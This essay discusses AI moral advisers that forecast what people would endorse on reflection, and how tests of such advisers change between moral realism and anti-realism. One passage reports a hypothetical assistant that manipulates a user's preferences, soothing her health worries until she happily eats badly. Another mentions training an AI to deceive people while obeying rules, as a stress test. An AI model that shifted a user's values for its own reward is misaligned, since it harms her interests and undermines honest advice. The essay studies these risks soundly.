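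Finally, researchers can tell people what changed their view and ask whether they still endorse it. People can't be relied on to notice this themselves. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* describes an experiment in which 80% of participants denied that ChatGPT's statements had influenced their answers, though answers tended to agree with the statements participants had read. It would be more useful to tell the daughter, for example, that people who used the adviser were ten points more likely to endorse the move than people who didn't, than to ask her whether it influenced her. If she replies that the adviser told her true things about falls that she hadn't known, that is decent evidence that the change is her own.

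Disclosure doesn't undo influence, though. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even after they were warned about its bias. The influence may also produce the endorsement, as with the novel that turns altruists into egoists. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Because developers trained it to maximize a user's future satisfaction, the assistant instead soothes her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly and approves of what it did.

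Going by people's original wishes isn't a general solution either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot that did this would encourage the unhealthy thought patterns a patient arrived with. They compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each one either allows bad influence or restricts the AI so much that it would often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

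### Turning a forecast into advice

Suppose the adviser has a good record on sealed forecasts and expects 70% of people in the daughter's position to endorse the move. It still has to decide what to tell her. It could say that she ought to move her mother. This is easy to act on, but it hides the 30% the adviser expects not to endorse the move, and it makes a prediction sound like a moral judgment.

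It could instead report the whole distribution, telling her that about 70 in 100 people like her endorse the move and that most of the others give more weight to a wish expressed when her mother was well. This is more honest, and if the daughter shares the minority's concern, she will see it in the report. But learning that 70% endorse the move may also sway her towards the forecast, much as a verdict would.

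Or the adviser could leave out the numbers and list the considerations that most often change people's minds in either direction, such as how common night-time falls are and how residents feel after three months. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, favour roughly this kind of advice. They compare telling a friend that it is raining with pointing out of the window so she can see for herself. They prefer an adviser that asks questions, as Socrates did, because someone who only receives verdicts gets no practice in moral judgment and may become worse at it.

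*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes an earlier and more ambitious design that would give conditional verdicts. It would start from the user's own principles, gather the facts and tell her what she ought to do if those are her principles. For example, someone who cares about animals could ask it to find a suitable restaurant. If a user couldn't state her principles, it would infer them from her answers to questions about various situations. It could also rank several options by how well they fit her principles. Giubilini and Savulescu present it as a version of Firth's ideal observer that is informed and dispassionate but takes its values from the user.

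This adviser doesn't forecast what the user will conclude, so it could tell the daughter that the move conflicts with her principles even if she would never come to agree. It has no incentive to steer her unless somebody scores it on her agreement, but without that score its advice is harder to check.

Giubilini and Savulescu want their AI moral adviser to change people. If it told a would-be utilitarian to give away half her income, she might decide to give a third, or give up utilitarianism. They reject moral relativism and hope that the program would develop its users' values, as an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". They would also have a pool of moral experts choose filters, so that it never recommended killing or stealing. A similar filter would stop it from advising Caligula to torture a prisoner, even if it predicted with high confidence that he would endorse the advice. But whoever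 chooses the experts can't rely only on predicted endorsement if the filters are supposed to override it.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that people don't have a stable set of values to enter into such a program, because they partly construct their values in response to the situation and the options in front of them. The program might therefore infer different principles from the daughter's answers on Monday and on Friday. Liu and colleagues also point out that users can ignore advice they dislike and get a second opinion.

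### Do people respond to the reasons?

The case for giving considerations depends on people weighing them. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o but attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable, but the attribution had no detectable effect on how much the advice moved them.

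In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions. It gave half of them useless answers, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These people rated the chatbot far lower than the others did, but when it then gave sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, they were about as likely as the others to follow it.

The participants judged the adviser correctly and took its advice anyway, so a forecasting record may not protect people from poor advisers. The record was meant to solve the credentials problem by letting people who can't judge moral advice judge the adviser instead. Publishing it may therefore help a regulator, or a hospital choosing which system to offer, more than it helps the person asking for advice.

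In the third study, the chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people, giving each person good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. Good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than none. Across these two groups, people moved an average of about 8 points towards the recommendation, while those given absurd reasons moved about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as it seems good enough. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that people accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether it supposedly came from a chatbot or a human adviser.

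These results may understate how thoughtful people are. The reason for selling the laptop online is obvious: it brings in another $100, and the version without reasons repeated both prices. A recommendation alone may have prompted people to supply the argument themselves. Reasons could make more difference to the daughter, who doesn't already know how people with dementia fare after a move. She also has a month, and Paxton, Ungar and Greene found that a strong argument persuaded people more than a weak one only when they had extra time to think.

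Still, people may not weigh the reasons an adviser gives them, and a list of considerations can steer them as effectively as a verdict while appearing less directive. The operator could measure how much each format steers people by randomly assigning formats and comparing users' final judgments with those of people who received no advice.

Someone who isn't in a hurry can also wait to see the forecast. At the start of the month, the adviser would give the daughter considerations on both sides, in random order, and seal its prediction. She would write down her conclusion before opening the prediction, and the adviser would be scored only against that conclusion. Then she would read how people in her position are split, and why. If she was in the minority, she could look at what had persuaded the others and decide whether she had missed something or cared more than they did about what her mother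 wanted.

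## What becomes of the tests a realist would use

If moral realism is true, an adviser could correctly forecast every judgment the daughter makes and still give her bad advice. A realist would therefore want other tests, such as checking the adviser's verdicts on settled cases or comparing them with an ethicist's. An anti-realist who accepts the proposal can run most of the same tests, but passing them often means something different, and one test no longer makes sense.

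### Right when everyone else would be wrong

Suppose an AI adviser says that killing pigs to test heart valves is wrong, even though every human would approve of it after unlimited reflection. A realist can believe the adviser is right, because there might be a moral fact about pigs that human minds can't grasp, just as dogs can't grasp prime numbers. Some people hope that AI will eventually understand morality better than we do. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

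If ideal reflection is what makes a moral judgment correct, an adviser that disagrees with all ideally reflective people is wrong, because there is nothing else for its verdict to match. No adviser could then pass a test that requires it to be right when all such people would disagree with it.

An adviser can disagree with an actual poll and still be right, because what people endorse after limited reflection may differ from what they would endorse after ideal reflection. Suppose 60% of participants in the health ministry's poll accept the experiment after a weekend of deliberation. The adviser objects that the briefing never mentioned the months each pig spends alone in a small pen, and forecasts that only 35% would accept the experiment if they knew. The ministry can test this forecast by adding the pens to the briefing and repeating the poll with new participants. If 36% of them accept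 the experiment, the adviser was right about something that the first group got wrong by its own standards.

The adviser has to say beforehand what the first group missed. Otherwise any adviser that disagreed with a poll could claim that people would eventually have agreed with it. The ministry also needs a reason to think the second briefing is better, since a slanted briefing could lower support just as much. It has a reason here, because a vet can confirm that the pens exist and the first group can say whether they would have wanted to know about them.

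### Settled cases

Any moral adviser should say that torturing a prisoner for fun is wrong. A realist would distrust one that didn't, but wouldn't trust one much more for saying so, since almost everybody gets this right.

The test means much the same under the proposal. A case is settled if people give the same answer after almost any reflection procedure, and a forecaster that can't predict those answers won't be much use on harder questions. But some verdicts look settled only because few people have examined them, so an anti-realist has to check by having people hear the best arguments against the usual verdict. In the classroom experiment on eating meat, one article and 50 minutes of discussion changed a fair number of answers.

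A realist can't use settled cases to estimate how often reflection reaches the truth, because people call a case settled when they are still sure of the answer after thinking about it. Reflection would score nearly 100% on settled cases even if it were hopeless on all others.

### Agreeing with ethicists and impressing readers

*MedEthEx* was an early attempt to automate an ethicist's judgment. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that a medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly four moral duties applied, then chose the response that seemed right overall. The program searched for a rule that would reproduce these choices. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the one who trained it. For a realist, agreement with that ethicist is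 good evidence only if the ethicist is reliable, and there is no independent way to check that.

The proposal offers a way to check whether agreement with ethicists is a useful test of moral advice. The ministry could ask a dozen ethicists for their verdicts before each poll and see whether participants end up agreeing with them. They might agree, since ethicists have already heard most of the arguments, or they might not, since ethicists may have grown used to conclusions that nobody else will accept.

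*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how the public rates AI moral explanations and advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults in the first study rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people, and slightly preferred the model's. In the second, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

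Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings don't support a claim that strong. People who need a moral expert are poorly placed to judge whose advice is correct, and GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead. The title of *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar point about an earlier comparison of GPT-4 with university students. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models favoured inaction even more than people do and had a bias towards answering yes or no that people lacked. Maier, one of the researchers, warns that compelling advice may not be sound.

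An anti-realist has slightly more reason than a realist to care about ratings, because people's approval matters under the proposal. But it matters only after they have reflected, and these raters had only just read the advice. A better study would give half the readers Appiah's advice and half GPT-4o's, rewritten in the same style, then have everyone hear objections and think for a month. The adviser whose verdicts more readers still endorsed would have passed a test that matters under the proposal.

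### When AI systems agree with each other

Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for moral conclusions on which different AI models converge, because models that were finding the truth should reach the same conclusions. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no moral question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three will be right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so when all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree, the same as a single model.

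Today's models are far from independent because they learn from much of the same text and their developers train them in similar ways. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that nearly all their moral explanations used the language of the highest stages in a well-known theory of moral development, regardless of a model's size or design. The paper attributes this to alignment training, though its evidence is only correlational. Models can also agree on the wrong decision, as all six did in the Shin-Kori simulations.

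Under the proposal, agreement among AI systems counts only if it predicts agreement among people after reflection. The ministry can check this against past polls. Suppose three models gave verdicts on 200 questions from those polls. They agreed on 120, and participants came to share their verdict on 84 of these, or 70%. On the other 80, participants sided with the majority of the models on 56, also 70%. In that case, a unanimous verdict would be no better than a two-to-one verdict at predicting what participants conclude.

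Realism and anti-realism differ most clearly over AI systems with no human training data. If such systems, built separately, all condemned the pig experiment, a realist should be very impressed, because the moral truth would be a natural explanation for their agreement. An anti-realist could find the agreement fascinating and still see no reason for humans to do as the systems say.

### Could it have condemned slavery?

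A harder test is whether an adviser would have rejected slavery on the evidence available in 1800. Current models all condemn slavery, but they learned that from us. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* points out that no prompt fully removes a modern model's hindsight. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that a modern model doesn't write in period style even when given examples of period prose. They tentatively conclude that researchers may need to train models on old texts from the start.

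Some researchers have begun to do this. *ProgressGym* uses nine centuries of text and 18 historical models to study whether AI can learn how moral progress happens. Another model, Talkie, was meant to be trained only on texts published before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its output treats a second world war as unlikely. But according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, its output also identifies Franklin D. Roosevelt as president from 1933 to 1937, so its training data must have included later material. A single misdated history of abolition could similarly invalidate a test about slavery.

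Even a model trained on nothing written after 1800 would have read the abolitionists, so condemning slavery would only require it to pick the right side of an existing debate. A model that condemned everything would also pass. The test should therefore include causes that we think reformers got wrong. For a model like Talkie, eugenics would be a good choice, since many educated people of the time considered it progressive. Researchers should also train the model to be harmless by the norms of its day. *Token and Taboo* raises the worry that training models to be harmless by current norms makes them worse at questioning those norms. In 1850, such training might have taught a model never to defend interracial relationships.

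If a model passed all these tests, a realist could conclude that its method can escape the prejudices of its time. But the realist would be grading the model by present-day moral views. *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes a sceptic who would respond that, even if values drifted at random, people who accept their own culture's values would naturally think earlier cultures were further from the truth. Schwitzgebel proposes checking whether cultures with different starting points tend to move towards the same values and stay there. Such convergence would be evidence against random drift, but an anti-realist could explain it by human nature.

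Under the proposal, the question becomes what people in 1800 would have endorsed after reflection, and the answer depends on which people. Enslaved people didn't need a weekend of briefing to conclude that slavery was wrong. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and the equality of all humans before God, but slavery's defenders disputed how these principles applied. Even after reflection, most slaveholders might have gone on defending slavery, in which case a forecaster who predicted this would have scored well. Perhaps much longer reflection would have changed their minds, but nobody can now run the procedure to find out.

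Researchers can still check whether a model predicts how moral views later changed. This isn't quite the same as predicting what people would endorse on reflection, since views change because of wars and new generations as well as arguments. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that past moral errors often rested on bad factual claims. For example, people argued that women should be barred from a profession because women didn't want to enter it. Shulman says that if this had been true, the bar would have been unnecessary. An adviser that noticed this at the time would deserve credit from both realists and anti-realists.

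### Borrowing methods from fields with answers

Shulman would approach difficult questions, including philosophical ones, by first finding out which ways of reasoning work where we can check the answers. Developers would train AI systems to follow explicit rules, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking how one would judge a dispute if the two sides swapped places. They would keep the rules that did best on checkable questions. The list of rules should be short, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in it. Developers would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it could no longer do so. As a final check, they could give the system only what people knew in 1900 and see whether it anticipated quantum mechanics, before asking it the questions nobody can check.

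Simple rules can make research much more reliable. Shulman says that perhaps half of the results in prestigious journals hold up when other scientists repeat the study. Results hold up much more often when journals accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the findings.

For a realist, the plan depends on whether methods that work in physics also work in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this plan is arguably the most promising one, but admits that the methods may not work in ethics, because good moral reasoning may need the right starting intuitions. For instance, a preference for simple theories has served physicists well, but in ethics it might favour the theory that only pleasure and pain matter, whether or not that theory is true.

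An anti-realist can avoid part of this leap, because what people will conclude after reflection can be checked. Moral forecasting can therefore be one of the fields in which the methods compete. The winning method would forecast people's judgments well, but it might still be a bad way for people to reflect. The nurse on the hospital committee doesn't have to prefer simple moral theories just because physicists benefit from preferring simple physical ones. But she may welcome the rule about swapping sides, because it catches a kind of bias she already wants to avoid.

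Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder", based on the observation that people can recognize better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions. Developers would use the grades to build better systems, which would then grade the next generation. This would repeat until the AI systems were far better at philosophy than any human.

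Small errors could build up. If each generation had a 5% chance of rewarding the wrong qualities and nobody corrected this, the ladder would have only a 60% chance of still being on course after ten generations (0.95¹⁰). Moral reasoning is also hard to grade neutrally. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian might well disagree about whether an argument that ignored a promise had left out anything important.

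If each generation of AI systems grades the next, a realist would think the final system worth having provided every generation graded well, but the people who start the process can't tell whether that will happen. Under the proposal, developers can check each generation by having it make sealed forecasts of what people will endorse, which would catch a drift towards arguments that appeal only to AI systems. But even a system that surpassed humans at philosophy would have to predict what humans would accept, and its reasoning would matter only so far as it helped with that or improved people's own reflection.

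### Watching how people's lives go

Observers can also test an adviser by watching what happens to people who follow its advice. If their lives repeatedly improve, and nothing else important has changed, the best explanation may be that the adviser knows what is right. Observers need some moral judgment to recognize an improvement, but much less than they would need to give the advice. The test suits a close-knit village, where neighbours know who advised whom and how it turned out.

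AI systems could make it practical elsewhere. An operator could randomly assign thousands of consenting users to one of two advisers and compare how the two groups and their families were doing a year later. Randomization would largely rule out the possibility that one adviser had luckier users.

A person can act wrongly and still do well. A son who keeps his inheritance and leaves his mother in a cheap care home may have an excellent year. Counting the mother's life as well as the son's helps, but someone then has to decide how to weigh her misery against his enjoyment of the money. A realist can treat good outcomes as evidence of right action only by assuming that the two usually go together.

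The proposal leaves much of this test intact, because falls, quarrels and sleepless nights are facts whether or not there are moral facts. Under the proposal, researchers could weigh these outcomes by showing them to people and asking what they now endorse. The daughter could read an account of her mother's year in the home and say whether she would make the same choice again. She may have come to terms with the move partly because she can't undo it, so researchers should put the same question to people who are still deciding.

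### Is predicting verdicts a moral skill?

Several recent papers object that an AI system could give all the right verdicts without being morally competent. This directly threatens the proposal, since a forecaster's whole skill is predicting verdicts. But only some versions of the objection depend on moral realism.

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguishes moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which requires giving them for the right reasons. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* reports the researchers' worry that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data without any moral reasoning. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, quotes their argument that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable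 moral performance at scale". That argument doesn't presuppose realism, because it is about how a system will handle new cases. A forecaster that had only memorized old polls would also fail on those cases, so audits that included unfamiliar questions would largely address the researchers' worry.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare moral forecasting with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. This is a strong argument against systems like Delphi, which predict quick judgments, and an anti-realist can accept it. People give up the mistake about division when someone shows them 6 ÷ ½, and they might give up a hasty moral judgment similarly. But the comparison works against a forecaster of ideal reflection only if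 people could still be wrong after reflection had corrected everything it could, which realists believe about ethics and these anti-realists deny.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, bases its objection on disagreement instead. Of the 69 studies of AI moral competence they surveyed, 52 compared models' answers with reference answers. They think this is usually a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. They would rather test whether a system avoids unreasonable verdicts, justifies its verdicts well, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. None of these tests requires realism. The objection from disagreement counts against an adviser that turns 60% support into a verdict, but much less against one that reports the split. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also starts from the existence of many values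 and proposes to measure competence without human reference answers.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a more demanding sense of competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current language models lack competence in this sense. An expressivist may find this objection more persuasive than a realist does, since expressivists think that judging something wrong partly consists in being against it. The objection doesn't make the forecasts less accurate, but it gives another reason to doubt that accurate forecasting is enough to make something a moral expert.

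### Testing the reasons

Kilov and colleagues also tested moral reasoning itself. They asked six models and some members of the public to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what other information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from AI. On 12 cases from earlier research, every model's answers did at least as well as the human ones on all five tasks, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case.

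A second experiment used 12 new cases that buried the important features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at finding those features. Many existing tests pick out the important features for the model, and the daughter would do the same if she typed a neat summary of her dilemma. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Professional philosophers also took part, and the raters found their answers no better than the public's. The ratings alone can't show whether philosophers have no special skill at this or the raters couldn't recognize it.

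A realist values good reasoning because it makes true conclusions more likely. Under the proposal, it matters because people are more likely to stand by a judgment if its reasons survive criticism. In both cases, the stated reasons have to be the ones that led to the verdict. None of the 69 studies in Snoswell and colleagues' survey checked this, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that some models' justifications didn't match the actions they chose.

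Consistency looks like an easier test. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls it an uncontroversial requirement that an adviser give the same advice on the same issue. This seems right for advice whether or not moral realism is true, but accurate forecasts of what a group would endorse can contradict each other, as can happen when three people on the hospital committee vote on two premises and a conclusion.

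| | The pigs suffer badly | If they suffer badly, the experiment is wrong | The experiment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeon | Yes | No | No |
| Vet | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's judgments are consistent, but majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. An adviser could correctly predict all three majority judgments, but it would contradict itself if it endorsed them all. Snoswell and colleagues raise this problem for any attempt to combine a community's judgments into one answer key. The adviser can avoid it by presenting the majority judgments as forecasts and giving its own advice separately, but it must then decide which of them to disagree with.

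### The error that reflection leaves in place

A realist can point out that every test that relies on people's considered judgments will miss errors that survive reflection. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that careful reflection may only make a person's beliefs consistent, so someone with the wrong starting points could stay wrong. Suppose that humans care too little about animals that look nothing like them, and that no amount of reflection would change this. People would then approve of shrimp farming after every procedure, however long the briefing or large the sample, and a good forecaster would score well for predicting their mistaken approval.

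An anti-realist can reply that if some further fact or argument would lead people to see their indifference as a mistake, then it is already a mistake by the standard of the ideal target. If nothing would, then calling it a mistake assumes a stance-independent moral fact, which is the point in dispute. The reply is consistent, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the shrimp's suffering matters whatever humans conclude.

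Whether there are moral facts affects how the forecasts should be used. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) suggests that if there are none, powerful AI systems should act like a parliament of the moral theories people would reach after ideal reflection. A theory that half of humanity would accept would get half the seats. If there are moral facts, the AI systems should try to discover and follow them, even if that means overruling everyone. A forecast of what people would accept on reflection would then be evidence about the moral facts, rather than a way to allocate seats.

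| Test | What a pass shows if there are stance-independent moral facts | What happens under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Being right where all ideally reflective people would disagree | Knowledge of a fact beyond human reach, though nobody could confirm it | Becomes empty |
| Being right against an actual poll | The adviser saw something the participants missed | Keeps its meaning if a fuller procedure could bear the adviser out |
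| Correct verdicts on settled cases | The adviser has no gross defects | Keeps its meaning, as an easy forecasting test |
| Agreement with ethicists | Reliability, if the ethicists are reliable | Changes: counts if ethicists' verdicts predict other people's considered judgments |
| High ratings from readers | Little, since readers may reward style | Changes: counts if approval lasts through reflection |
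| Convergence of separate AI systems | Evidence of truth, if their errors are independent | Changes: counts only if it predicts human convergence |
| Rejecting slavery on the evidence of the time | The method can escape the prejudices of its age | Changes: asks what people then would have endorsed, which is mostly uncheckable |
| Methods that work in checkable fields | Reliability, if the methods carry over to ethics | Changes: moral forecasting becomes one of the checkable fields |
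| The escalating ladder | Superhuman moral insight, if every generation graded well | Changes: each generation needs checking against people's considered judgments |
| Advisees' lives going well | Moral knowledge, if right action usually turns out well | Partly keeps its meaning: outcomes inform people's reflection |
| Good reasoning | The conclusions are more likely to be true | Changes: the conclusions are more likely to survive criticism |
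| Consistency | The adviser avoids one kind of error | Keeps its meaning for advice, but not for forecasts of group opinion |
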